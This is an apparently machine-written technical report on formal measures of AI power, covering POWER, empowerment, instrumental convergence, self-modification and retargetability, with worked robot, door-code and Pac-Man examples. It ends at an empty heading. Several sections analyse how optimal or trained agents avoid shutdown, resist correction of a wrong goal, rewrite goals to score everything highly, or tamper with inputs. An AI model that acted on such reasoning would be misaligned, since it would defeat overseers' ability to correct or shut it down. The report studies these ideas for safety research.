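# Computation, memory and self-improvement in formal measures of power

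## How optimal-policy measures define power

In AI research, a measure of power is a formula that assigns a number to an agent's situation based on how much the agent could do from there. An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a person. Safety researchers want such a formula for two reasons. A capable AI system might gather power because power helps with nearly any task, and people might gradually lose power as they hand decisions over to machines. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) cite both reasons in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*.

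*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gives an influential definition of an agent's power as how well it would do, averaged over many goals, if it followed the best possible plan for each goal. Any measure that assumes the agent follows the best possible plan is an optimal-policy measure. Under this assumption, an agent has no use for a faster computer, a larger memory or better software, because it already has the best plan for every goal. Yet these are among the first things that many people expect a power-seeking AI to go after. Researchers disagree about whether this is a defect and, if it is, how to fix it.

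### States, actions, rewards and policies

The definition is based on the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, lists five parts of an MDP: a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor. The agent always sees which state it is in, and the next state depends only on the present state and the action.

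As an example, suppose a robot is in a building with a hall, a cellar, a study and a bedroom, where each room is a state. The robot starts in the hall and has to leave it for either the cellar or the study. The cellar door locks behind it, so it can't leave once it enters. The study and the bedroom adjoin, and the robot can stay in either one or move between them indefinitely.

A reward function represents a goal by assigning a number to each state. Suppose the hall has reward 0, the cellar 0.5, the study 0.2 and the bedroom 0.9, and at each time step the robot receives the reward of the room it is in. The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward one step away is multiplied by 0.9, a reward two steps away by 0.81, and so on. A policy specifies what the agent does in every state. This robot has eight policies, because it has two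 choices in each of three rooms and none in the cellar.

An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats for a given goal and discount factor γ. With γ = 0.9, going to the cellar earns 4.5 in total, while walking through the study to the bedroom and staying there earns 7.47, so the optimal policy heads for the bedroom. With γ = 0.1, rewards beyond the next step barely count. The cellar is then worth about 0.056 and the bedroom route 0.03, so the optimal policy goes to the cellar. The total that an optimal policy earns from a state $s$ under a reward function $R$ is the optimal value of that state, $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$.

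### The formula

Turner and colleagues begin with what philosophers call the dispositional view, on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They therefore take the reward function out of the MDP, keep the states, actions and chances of movement, and let the goal vary. Their measure, which they write in capitals as POWER to keep it apart from the everyday word, is

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

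In this formula, $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get from state $s$ if its reward function is $R$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it cannot control. $\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}$ is an average over reward functions drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which can represent an observer's uncertainty about the agent's goal. In the simplest case, each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

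The total reward grows without limit as γ approaches 1, because later rewards are hardly discounted. The weights on rewards from the next step onward add up to γ/(1−γ), so multiplying by the fraction in front, (1−γ)/γ, turns the total into an average reward per step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, POWER does too.

The robot's building matches part of a diagram in which Turner and colleagues calculate scores under uniform random rewards. From the cellar, the robot receives the cellar's reward at every future step whatever it does, so its score is the mean of one uniform draw between 0 and 1, which is 1/2. From the study, the optimal policy goes to whichever of the two rooms has the higher reward and stays there. Its average reward per step is then the larger of two draws, which has a mean of 2/3. Neither score depends on γ.

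Their diagram also has a case in between. If the bedroom were only a passage, where the robot had to return to the study after one step, the study's POWER would be $(2/3 + \gamma/2)/(1+\gamma)$, which falls from nearly 2/3 for a short-sighted robot to nearly 7/12 for a far-sighted one. The robot can still go to the passage when the passage has the higher reward, but it can collect that reward only every other step. So POWER depends on whether the robot can keep an option, as well as on how many options it has.

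Turner and colleagues prove that no state's POWER can exceed the highest reward in any state, averaged over goals. A state reaches this limit if the agent can get from it to every state in one step and can stay in each one. With four states whose rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the limit is 4/5. The limit depends only on the set of states and the distribution of goals, so the agent cannot raise it.

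### Seeking power, and what the theorems prove

One action "seeks" more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. The definition compares actions and does not refer to motives. In the hall, the robot has a POWER of nearly 3/4 when γ is close to 1, because three lasting outcomes are still open to it. Any action it takes next lowers its POWER, to 2/3 if it goes to the study and to 1/2 if it goes to the cellar. Going to the study is still the POWER-seeking action, because it leaves the robot with more POWER than going to the cellar would.

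POWER scores alone don't establish that agents *tend* to seek power, because the scores depend on the choice of goals. If $\mathcal{D}$ contains only the goal "be in the cellar", the cellar has the highest POWER possible. Turner and colleagues avoid this dependence by counting permutations. They define the orbit of a reward function as the set of all reward functions produced by shuffling which state gets which reward. Their theorems compare how many members of an orbit favour each of two actions.

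The robot's case has a short proof. If a reward function makes the cellar strictly the better choice, the cellar must have a higher reward than the study. Swapping those two rewards makes staying in the study worth what staying in the cellar was worth before, and gives the cellar the study's lower reward, so the study becomes the better choice. Each reward function that favours the cellar thus has a partner that favours the study, and no two share a partner. Among the shuffles of any reward function, those that favour the cellar therefore never outnumber those that favour the study, and there can be fewer of them. For example, if one room has a reward of 1 and all the others have 0, the cellar is the best choice in one shuffle and the study door is the best choice in two. In the remaining shuffle, where the hall has the reward, the choice makes no difference.

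The swap works because the building has a symmetry. Everything the robot can do by going to the cellar has a matching copy among the things it can do by going to the study. Turner and colleagues prove that when one action's options contain a copy of another's in this sense, and the two sets of options meet some conditions on how they connect, the action with more options has at least as much POWER, and is optimal at least as often, across most permutations of any reward function. This holds at every discount factor, though few environments have so exact a symmetry. A further theorem, for agents that maximize only their long-run average reward, is much easier to apply because it requires comparing only the sets of places or cycles in which the agent could end up. An MDP usually represents shutdown as a single state with no exit, like the cellar, and there are usually many other places to end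 up, so for most permutations the optimal policy avoids shutdown. In Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive leads to thousands of other possible endings. The same theorem therefore implies that long-run optimal policies tend not to run into the nearest ghost, whatever the game's actual scoring.

Optimal agents do not always go where POWER is highest, as a counterexample from Turner and colleagues shows. In a small world with uniform random rewards, as γ approaches 1, an agent can go north to a state with a POWER of 3/4 or north-east to a state with a POWER of 2/3. Going north is optimal for only 1/3 of goals. The agent can reach three lasting outcomes from the northern state, but it can reach two of them from the other state as well, so going north is a detour if it wants one of those two. POWER averages how well the agent does across goals,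 so it can be high at a state that the agent has no reason to visit under most goals.

Another weakness of the counting is that it gives every permutation of a reward function equal weight, although people who build AI systems do not choose reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but add that it may be hard to specify a reward function that avoids bad power-seeking. They also caution that learned policies are rarely optimal, that agents cannot observe the full state in many real tasks, and that their results do not mathematically prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. An appendix defines suboptimal POWER, a variant for agents that cannot find the best plan. Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extended the theorems to a wide range of other decision procedures. By May 2023, however, he had added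 a note to his earlier blog post on the work, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it "practically irrelevant to alignment".

### Empowerment

The other main measure, empowerment, goes back to 2005 work by Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) define it in *Empowerment* as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings. This is the most information, in bits, that the agent could pass to its own future observations through its choice of actions. In a deterministic world, it is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach in a fixed number of steps.

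For the robot looking one step ahead, empowerment is 1 bit in the study (two reachable rooms) and 0 bits in the cellar, so the two measures agree on the ranking. They differ in other respects. Empowerment requires choosing how many steps to look ahead, and Turner and colleagues draw a small world in which its value depends on whether that number is odd or even. Empowerment also doesn't take goals into account. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that an assistant built to maximise a person's empowerment could prefer an interface with vast influence over things irrelevant to all of the person's possible goals.

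Empowerment, like POWER, does not depend on the strategy an agent actually follows. Salge and colleagues note that the calculation assumes the controller is free to choose any action, so a clumsy controller and a clever one in the same body and the same room have the same empowerment. Heitzig and Potham's alternative, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues build on, instead uses a model of how a person behaves to score that person's chance of attaining each of many goals. When Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated random environments, the measures they compared gave the same best state only about half the time. The choice of formula therefore matters even in toy cases, and the field has not settled on one.

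### The informal list behind the formulas

Turner and colleagues were trying to make an older, informal argument precise. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes an agent's final goals, which it pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that attaining some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. From this he infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

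Bostrom discusses five instrumental goals. Self-preservation is useful because an agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal. Goal-content integrity means keeping one's present final goals from being altered, since an agent with different goals would stop pursuing its present ones. Cognitive enhancement means becoming more rational and intelligent, and so making better decisions. Technological perfection means finding more efficient ways to turn inputs into whatever the agent values, and one of his examples is an algorithm that runs a software agent's mental functions faster on the same hardware. The last is resource acquisition, which can also support computation, since a superintelligence could use extra resources to run itself faster and for longer.

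Bostrom expects many kinds of agent, though not all, to want to improve their own cognition. He thinks this would be very valuable to an agent with open-ended goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence. But an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for its own intelligence, and thinking uses resources. His example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

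POWER handles self-preservation well, because death leaves the agent almost no options and so scores low. Cognitive enhancement is harder to place. Its benefit, as Bostrom describes it, is better decision-making, but $V^*_R$ already assumes the best decisions for every goal. The formula includes the agent's state and the discount rate, but nothing about how the agent works out what to do.

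## Why computation, memory and self-improvement add nothing to the score

Computation, memory and self-improvement add nothing to an agent's POWER, for three different reasons. Computation adds nothing because the formula uses the value of the best policy, however much computation the agent would need to find it. Memory adds nothing because the agent always sees the whole state and so has no use for a record of the past. Self-improvement adds nothing because new software leaves the agent with the same set of possible policies. Since the reasons differ, a repair that gives value to memory, for example, may still give none to computation.

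### Computation: the maximum costs nothing

Turner and colleagues also write the optimal value in a form that shows where computation disappears. For each policy, they list how often the agent would visit each state if it followed that policy from state $s$, giving later visits less weight. They call the list a visit distribution, $\mathbf{f}$, and write $\mathcal{F}(s)$ for the set of all the lists available from $s$. If $\mathbf{r}$ is the list of rewards, one for each state, then

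$$V^*_R(s,\gamma) = \max_{\mathbf{f}\in\mathcal{F}(s)} \mathbf{f}(\gamma)^\top \mathbf{r}.$$

The product on the right is the sum of each state's discounted visits times its reward. For example, the robot might start in the study with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 0.2 in the study and 0.9 in the bedroom. If it stays in the study, it makes 10 discounted visits there (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ...), worth 2. If it goes to the bedroom and stays, it makes 1 discounted visit to the study and 9 to the bedroom, worth 8.3. If it alternates, it makes about 5.3 to the study and 4.7 to the bedroom, worth about 5.3. The optimal value is the largest of these, 8.3.

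The symbol "max" stands for that largest number, not for a search that the robot carries out. The formula doesn't include the robot's processor, so the value would still be 8.3 if the processor took a week to compare the three numbers.

With three options this hardly matters, but the number of policies grows very fast. It equals the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states, so a building with 10 rooms and 4 doors in each has about a million policies, and one with 100 such rooms has about $10^{60}$. Standard algorithms handle 100 rooms easily because they work state by state instead of checking every policy. But a building with 100 light switches has about $10^{30}$ combinations of on and off, each of which is a separate state, and no computer could go through them all. The maximum is still as well defined as it is for three options.

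A beginner and a grandmaster who take over the same chess position against the same opponent have the same POWER, just as a clumsy controller and a clever one have the same empowerment.

### A door with a code

The following example is original to this report. A robot stands on the porch of a locked building. A notice on the door gives the inputs to a calculation whose answer is the door code. There are 1,000 candidate codes. Checking a candidate against the notice takes one unit of computation, and the robot may enter only a code that it has verified. Its computation budget for choosing what to do is 100 checks.

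The robot can stay on the porch for good or, if it gets in, settle in any of ten rooms, which makes eleven lasting states. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the robot knows all the rewards. It is also far-sighted (γ is close to 1), so only the state where it ends up matters.

The calculation needs the average of the highest of $n$ such draws. The chance that all $n$ draws fall below some number $x$ is $x^n$, so the chance that the highest exceeds $x$ is $1 - x^n$. Adding this up over all $x$ between 0 and 1 gives the average:

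$$\int_0^1 (1 - x^n)\,dx = 1 - \frac{1}{n+1} = \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

The optimal-policy score takes the maximum over all the robot's possible policies. One of these is to check the correct candidate first, enter it, and walk to the best of the ten rooms. The maximum includes this policy even though the robot has no way of knowing which candidate to check first. All eleven places therefore count as within reach, and the robot's POWER is 11/12, or about 0.917, whether its budget is 500 checks or one.

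Suppose someone offers to raise the robot's budget from 100 checks to 500 if it gives up one of the ten rooms for good. Ten lasting places would remain, so its POWER would fall to 10/11, or about 0.909. Refusing the offer is therefore the POWER-seeking action under Turner and colleagues' definition.

The robot's actual prospects point the other way. Since it has no idea which candidate is correct, it checks them in an arbitrary order. With 100 checks it has a 0.1 chance of finding the code. If it finds the code, it gets the best of eleven places, and if it doesn't, it stays on the porch, which has an average reward of 1/2. Its expected result is

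$$0.1 \times \frac{11}{12} + 0.9 \times \frac{1}{2} \approx 0.092 + 0.450 = 0.542.$$

After the sale it has a 0.5 chance of finding the code and, if it does, gets the best of ten places:

$$0.5 \times \frac{10}{11} + 0.5 \times \frac{1}{2} \approx 0.455 + 0.250 = 0.705.$$

So the robot should take the offer. It should give up the room for as few as two extra checks, because its expected result is slightly higher with 102 checks and nine rooms than with 100 checks and ten rooms. Under the optimal-policy measure, no number of extra checks would make up for losing the room.

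Unlike the score of 11/12, these expected results depend on how the robot thinks. They hold for a robot that checks candidates in an arbitrary order, and a robot with a shortcut that rules out half the candidates would do better. An optimal-policy measure doesn't require a description of the robot's thinking, which makes it much easier to define and to prove things about.

### Information is worth something to an ideal agent

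An ideal robot would still benefit from some kinds of help with the door. Suppose the notice is in a locked drawer instead of on the door. Without the inputs, even an ideal robot cannot tell one candidate from another, so it stays on the porch with an expected result of 1/2. With the key to the drawer it would get 11/12, so the key is worth 5/12. When the notice is on the door, the code follows from what the robot can already see, so help with the calculation is worth nothing to it.

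The general result behind the value of the key is a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Good proved that an ideal Bayesian agent never expects to do worse by making a free observation before it decides. Such an agent assigns probabilities to the possible states of the world, revises them by the rules of probability when it learns something, and chooses the act with the highest expected utility. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) gives the short proof.

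Let $f(j,k)$ be what act $j$ contributes to expected utility through the cases in which the agent would observe result $k$. If the agent decides without looking, it has to pick one act for all the results together, and the best it can expect is the right-hand side below. If it looks first, it can pick a different act for each result, which gives the left-hand side:

$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k) \;\geq\; \max_j \sum_k f(j,k).$$

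Choosing an act separately for each result can't be worse than choosing one act for all of them. The two are equally good only if some single act is best whatever the agent observes.

Torsell's paper describes an earlier version of the argument by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who in 1931 considered a photographer deciding whether to travel to a country town on Sunday. With made-up numbers, the trip is worth 30 in fine weather and −10 in rain, staying at home is worth 0, and the two kinds of weather are equally likely. Without a forecast, going is the better choice, with an expected value of 10. With a free and reliable forecast, the photographer goes only when it will be fine, which raises the expected value to 15, so the forecast is worth 5. If the trip were worth 5 even in rain, the photographer would go in any case and the forecast would be worth nothing.

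The theorem requires that the observation not disturb what the agent cares about, as Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge*. His example is an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is. The agent must also be certain that it will revise its probabilities correctly and then choose the best act. The theorem doesn't count the computation this takes, since it simply takes a separate maximum after each possible result. It also assumes Leonard Savage's decision theory, in which an act's value depends on what it would bring about. It fails in theories that also judge an act by what it indicates about things it doesn't affect.

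### Computation is not

Skyrms also notes that an observation is worth nothing to an agent that is already certain of its result. In the usual theory, an ideal Bayesian gives probability 1 to every logical and mathematical truth, an assumption known as logical omniscience. Such an agent is already certain of the result of every calculation, so working out the door code from the notice is worth nothing to it.

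People are plainly not like this. Schwarz's *Logical omniscience* lists ordinary behaviour that makes the assumption look wrong, such as saying that one doesn't know the twelfth digit of pi or making a stupid move in chess. Elga and Rayo (2021) give a sharper example in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*. Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. Seconds before noon, Watson learns that Moriarty has left the answer on a note within easy reach. Watson should obviously look. But the standard theory treats him as certain of the answer from the start, so it implies that looking gains him nothing and that even this tiny effort would be irrational.

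Elga and Rayo conclude that standard decision theory is incomplete and show why it is hard to complete. An agent required to respect only the *obvious* logical consequences of its beliefs would still have to respect long proofs, because a long proof can consist entirely of obvious steps. To respect the step from one statement to another that follows from it, the agent must give the second at least as much probability as the first. If the probability may not fall at any step, it cannot fall between the first line and the last. Elga and Rayo instead give an agent several sets of probabilities, each of which guides its choices in different conditions. A crossword solver, for example, may know how to spell "dreamt" and still fail to think of it when looking for a word that ends in "mt".

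Thinking can have value in theories of this general kind. Skyrms extends Good's theorem to an agent that thinks without observing anything, provided that the agent trusts its thinking. Roughly, if the agent learned that reflection would lead it to give some claim a probability of 0.8, it would adopt 0.8 now. Such an agent never expects thinking to leave it worse off, as long as the thinking uses up nothing it values, and it expects to gain if the thinking might change its choice. Thinking still has no value for a logically omniscient agent, because further thought can't change its mind.

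The agent in an MDP is an especially pure case, because a real agent with the same description of the world would lack only computation. The right policy can be calculated from the states, actions, transition probabilities and reward function, and the formula scores the agent as if it already had that policy. The agent has nothing left to learn except how chance events turn out, which it sees as they happen.

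### Memory: the present state is enough

The policies in the formula depend only on the current state, so an agent following one doesn't use its history. A standard result about MDPs is that, for any reward function and discount factor, some policy of this kind does at least as well as every policy that also uses the agent's history.

Memory adds nothing to the score because the past affects the future only through the present state. If two copies of the robot are in the study, one having come from the hall and the other from the bedroom, both have the same doors in front of them, the same chances of ending up in each room and the same rewards to collect. The same choices are therefore best for both, and neither would benefit from a record of how it got there.

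Some goals depend on the past, such as "spend a night in the study and a night in the bedroom". A reward function that attaches a number to each room can't express this goal, so the modeller has to split each room into several states, for example "in the bedroom, having already slept in the study". The record is then part of the state, and the agent can read it at every step without needing any memory of its own. Pac-Man needs no such adjustment, because the screen already shows which dots are left and the player doesn't have to remember which ones Pac-Man has eaten.

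The standard model for tasks that hide something from the agent is the partially observable MDP, in which the agent's observations may reveal only part of the state. Memory is useful in these tasks. If a sign in the hall shows which room will flood, the robot needs that information when it can no longer see the sign.

The standard theory assumes that the agent has perfect memory, so its policy can depend on everything it has observed and done so far. If there are 10 possible observations at each step, there are $10^{20}$ possible sequences of observations after 20 steps, and an optimal policy can respond differently to each of them. The agent can instead summarize its history by keeping a probability for each possible state of the world and updating these probabilities after every observation. This summary is exact, but it can still be enormous. If a robot can't see whether each of 30 switches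 is on or off, it has to keep track of more than a billion probabilities, and storing and updating them doesn't lower its score.

So if someone extended POWER to partly observed worlds in the obvious way, by averaging these optimal values, a new window would raise the robot's score but a notebook would not. Good's theorem involves a similar idealisation. Torsell explains that Good treated an agent's existing evidence as a record, and treated consulting the record as another observation. The agent benefits from consulting the record until it has used everything in it, as long as doing so takes practically no resources.

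Memory is easier to add to a measure of power than computation. The measure can limit how much the agent stores and score the best policy that fits within that limit, so that even one more bit of storage can raise the score. It would still leave out the computation needed to find that policy, so a faster processor would not raise the score.

### Self-improvement: the same policies before and after

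The set $\mathcal{F}(s)$ depends only on the states, the actions and the chances of moving between states. An agent's software determines which available policy it follows. If the agent rewrites its software, it may follow a much better policy, but that policy was already available, so the maximum already accounted for it. Suppose the robot on the porch replaces its trial-and-error procedure with a formula that gives the door code in one step. Its expected result rises from 0.542 to 0.917, but its POWER stays at 11/12.

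Unlike a better planner, a change to the robot's body, such as a better gripper, can raise its POWER, because it can add to the set. Suppose the robot in the earlier building gets a tool that opens a one-way hatch from the cellar to the study. Without the tool, a robot in the cellar could only stay there, so its POWER was 1/2. With the tool, it can settle in the cellar, the study or the bedroom, and its POWER in the cellar rises to nearly 3/4 if it is far-sighted.

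One might object that this leaves out the act of rewriting, which an agent could choose like any other action. General reinforcement learning, a framework in which a policy can depend on the agent's whole history, has a model that includes it. Each action in the model consists of what the agent does in the world and the policy it installs to make its next choice, so the agent can replace its decision rule at every step.

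In this model, the ability to rewrite itself does not raise the best value an agent can achieve. No matter how an agent rewrites itself, its behaviour amounts to a choice of action after each series of observations. A policy that never rewrites itself could prescribe the same actions from the beginning and earn the same value. So there is always an optimal policy that never rewrites itself.

A stronger theorem covers every agent that starts out optimal, including those that rewrite themselves. Every policy such an agent installs chooses actions as good as those its original policy would have chosen. If a new policy would choose worse after some observation that could occur, installing it would lower the agent's expected total, so an optimal agent does not install it. The same reasoning applies to each later policy. The agent may still switch to an equally good policy, since it has no reason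 to prefer either one.

The theorem holds only if the agent predicts that the policy it installs will make its later choices, and judges the results by its current goal. If it judges the future by whatever goal it will have at the time, the best thing it can do is install a goal that gives everything the highest possible score. A chess program of this kind would rewrite itself to count every position as a win, and would then have no reason to play well. If the agent instead assumes that its present policy will go on making the choices whatever it installs, it is indifferent between rewrites and may damage itself by accident. Agents of either kind can be optimal by their own standard and still do arbitrarily badly at their original goal.

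The guarantee also requires that a rewrite affect the world only through the new policy's actions, which rules out rewrites that make the software faster, reduce its electricity use or change how other people treat the agent. The agent has to know which of its actions alter it and how. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent can reach. It concerns the agent's goal, not its inputs, so it doesn't stop an agent from tampering with the chessboard to appear to win.

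The result supports goal-content integrity, one of the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list, because an optimal agent that meets the conditions will not adopt a goal that would make it act worse as judged by its present goal. If its designers gave it the wrong goal, it will also resist their attempts to correct it. But the agent has no reason to seek cognitive enhancement, which is also on the list, because no rewrite could improve on a policy that is already the best.

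That second conclusion depends on the agent already being optimal. Designers often make a learning agent choose at random some of the time to make it explore, which usually lowers its expected score. If such an agent could edit its own software, it might well remove the random choices, and this would be an improvement by its own goal. A suboptimal agent can gain a great deal from rewriting itself, though it may also be unable to tell a good rewrite from a bad one.

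## The view that the omission is harmless

Someone can accept everything about the robot on the porch and still want to keep the optimal-policy measure as it is. On this view, the measure is meant to describe what a situation offers, and how well a particular agent would use what is offered is a separate question. Mixing the two makes both harder to answer.

### The position and the player

Turner defended something close to this view in a 2021 interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about AI safety research. He imagined two people who are both bad at chess and said that each has the power to win, because some way of playing is certain to beat an opponent that weak, even if neither of them ever finds it. Chess players often talk this way. When they say that White is winning, they are describing the position, and having a beginner play White doesn't make the statement false.

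Turner and Jacob Stavrianos had preliminary results on games like this, in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. They measured each player's power by the best payoff available against the other's actual strategy. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 1/2 and a loss as 0, the two bad players each have a power of 1, although the game has only one point in total. The players' powers add up to exactly one point only in a Nash equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. Filan found this strange, since everyone counts as powerful as long as everyone plays badly.

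Under this definition, White's score depends on Black's strategy and not on White's own, so if White takes lessons, White's score stays the same and Black's may fall. An optimal-policy measure can therefore still reflect one agent's self-improvement, as a drop in the others' scores. Someone who mainly worries that machines will take power from people may want to track the people's score.

### Training and good enough plans

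Defenders can also point to how developers build AI systems. Turner and colleagues note that reinforcement learning researchers aim to bring learned policies closer to optimal. They prove their results only for optimal policies in finite MDPs, but they expect the main conclusions to generalise.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give a reason to expect this. Suppose that, as a procedure runs for longer, its choices converge on ones that favour some larger set of outcomes under most goals. They conjecture that, under mild conditions, the procedure will already have this tendency after some finite running time. Their example is value iteration, a standard algorithm that starts with guesses about the value of each state and repeatedly corrects them until they approach the optimal values.

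An agent may not need to get very close to the optimum anyway. Turner makes this point in his dissertation, in reply to the objection that computational complexity would stop any AI from taking over the world. In 1940, when it seemed possible that Hitler would win the war, nobody would have dismissed the danger on the grounds that planning supply lines to North America involves problems too hard to solve exactly, because he could have managed with a decent plan.

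This argument is weaker for large worlds. In the building with 100 light switches, value iteration could not finish a single sweep, so a guarantee about what happens after enough sweeps is little help. Also, if an agent comes to resemble the optimal agent by computing for longer, then how good a guide the optimal agent is depends on how much the agent can compute, which the measure leaves out.

### A ceiling for an overseer

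An overseer may know a building well without knowing anything about the software of the robot on its porch. The optimal-policy score is useful here because no agent can beat it. An agent's policy earns at most the optimal value for each goal, so the agent's average over goals is at most the average of the optimal values.

The robot on the porch can expect no more than its POWER score of 11/12 with any number of checks, even if it rewrites its software overnight. An overseer who can accept a robot that does as well as 11/12 doesn't need to ask about its computation.

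The ceiling is often too high to be informative. It would still be 11/12 with a trillion candidate codes instead of 1,000. An overseer who relied on it would have to treat an agent as already having every password it could in principle calculate.

Tracking a ceiling also doesn't reveal changes beneath it. When the robot gives up a room in exchange for 400 extra checks, its ceiling drops slightly while its real prospects improve much more. An overseer who reacted only to a rising ceiling would miss this trade, and one who had already accepted the ceiling would have no reason to object to the trade.

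### Retargetability

The main technical support for the view is a theorem that Turner and Tadepalli prove without assuming that the agent chooses optimally. They assume instead that the agent is retargetable, meaning that changing its goal parameter can redirect its choices.

Let $\theta$ be the parameter, which could be a reward function or something much cruder. Let $p(X\mid\theta)$ be the probability that the decision procedure produces an outcome in the set $X$, and let $A$ and $B$ be two sets of outcomes. In the simplest case, a procedure is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if the same reordering of the entries of $\theta$ turns every parameter that makes $A$ more likely than $B$ into one that makes $B$ more likely than $A$.

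The stronger version requires $n$ such shuffles for the orbit of each $\theta$, where the orbit is again the set of all its shuffled versions. It adds two conditions. Every shuffled parameter must be one that the procedure could actually have, and two different shuffles must never produce the same parameter. Under these conditions, every orbit satisfies

$$\#\{\theta' : p(B\mid\theta') > p(A\mid\theta')\} \;\geq\; n \cdot \#\{\theta' : p(A\mid\theta') > p(B\mid\theta')\},$$

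where $\#$ is the number of parameters $\theta'$ in the orbit with the stated property. The proof is a count. Each parameter that favours $A$ yields $n$ parameters that favour $B$, and no parameter turns up twice.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with a Pac-Man who has three possible endings: a ghost kills him, he eats a cherry, or he eats an apple. Let $A$ contain only the ghost, and let $B$ contain the two fruits. Suppose the ghost has utility 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, so that a Pac-Man who maximises utility walks into the ghost. If the ghost swaps utilities with either fruit, Pac-Man goes for that fruit instead. The only other arrangement that leads him to the ghost gives the cherry 0 and the apple 5, and the same two swaps turn it into the two remaining arrangements. Of the six arrangements, two lead to the ghost and four to survival, which is the ratio the theorem guarantees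 for $n = 2$.

Now suppose that Pac-Man always picks the ending with the *lowest* utility. No agent could be worse at pursuing its goals, yet he still avoids the ghost in four of the six arrangements, because the ghost has the lowest utility in only two.

The theorem covers many other procedures. An agent that picks an ending at random survives two times in three whatever its parameter is. The theorem also covers a rule with a dial from 1 to 6 that sends Pac-Man to the ghost only at 1, and a learner that tries each action, estimates the rewards and settles on whichever looks best. Turner and Tadepalli extend the result to any procedure whose decisions depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. On his website, TurnTrout, Turner applies the idea to satisficers, which accept any plan that is good enough, and to planners that choose the plan whose expected utility is closest to a randomly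 generated number. The theorem does not cover an agent that goes to the ghost at every setting, because no shuffle changes where it goes.

A procedure's behavior depends on whether its goal attaches to actions or to their results. Turner and Tadepalli's longer example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player starts with a choice of five moves. Suppose the player will die unless the first move is down. A procedure that attaches a reward to each move will tend to choose one of the other four and die, whereas one that attaches rewards to where the player ends up will tend to go down and live. Only the second kind fits the informal argument about AI, and it is also the more useful kind to build.

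An agent's ability affects whether it meets the condition. If the designers reward a learner for being at the start of the game, any reasonable algorithm learns to stay there. If they move the reward to the end, most algorithms never reach it and learn nothing useful, so the designers can't redirect them from staying to finishing. The learning algorithm DQN cannot get out of the first room under any reward for collecting items. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, probably can. In the AXRP interview, Turner described the same limit by saying that power-seeking has to be "cognitively accessible" to an agent. He and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced training will therefore tend to produce power-seeking agents.

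### Goals that training leaves open

A count over all shuffles of a goal includes many goals that training would have ruled out. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count only the reward functions under which each action the agent took in training was the best one available. They call these reward functions the training-compatible goal set. They assume that the agent learns a reward function as its goal, not necessarily the one its designers used, and that this goal is a uniformly random draw from the set.

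An agent trained on the video game CoinRun shows how the set can contain an unintended goal. In its training levels the coin was always at the end, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit its training equally well. When the designers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then place the trained agent in a new situation where one action shuts it down and the others don't. In their model the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but it can return to certain other states repeatedly. If the agent is far-sighted enough to value repeated visits more than a single one, shutdown can be the best choice under a goal in the set only if that goal gives shutdown a higher reward than any of these states. Swapping the shutdown reward with the reward of one of these states then produces a new goal under which staying on is better. The agent saw neither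 the shutdown state nor the other state in training, so the new goal fits its training just as well as the old one.

With $n$ states of this kind, at least $n$ goals favour staying on for every goal that favours shutdown. Ties aside, the agent therefore avoids shutdown under at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals, which is 90% for nine states. The number of qualifying states grows with the agent's patience. For example, a state that the agent can reach in ten steps and then stay in qualifies once the discount factor γ exceeds about 0.82.

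The result depends on several strong assumptions, including that rewards are never negative, that the world is finite, and that no state from training is reachable from the new situation. Training also doesn't pick goals at random from everything that fits the data, but the argument needs only that it doesn't lean heavily towards the goals that favour shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar ask for future work to relax these assumptions, but their list omits the assumption that the agent acts optimally in the new situation for whatever goal it has learned. Turner and Tadepalli let the agent choose badly but count every permutation of its goal, while Krakovna and Kramar restrict the goals but assume the agent acts optimally. A result that covers a system with a trained goal and a limited ability to pursue it would have to both restrict the goals and let the agent choose badly.

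### Turner's reservations

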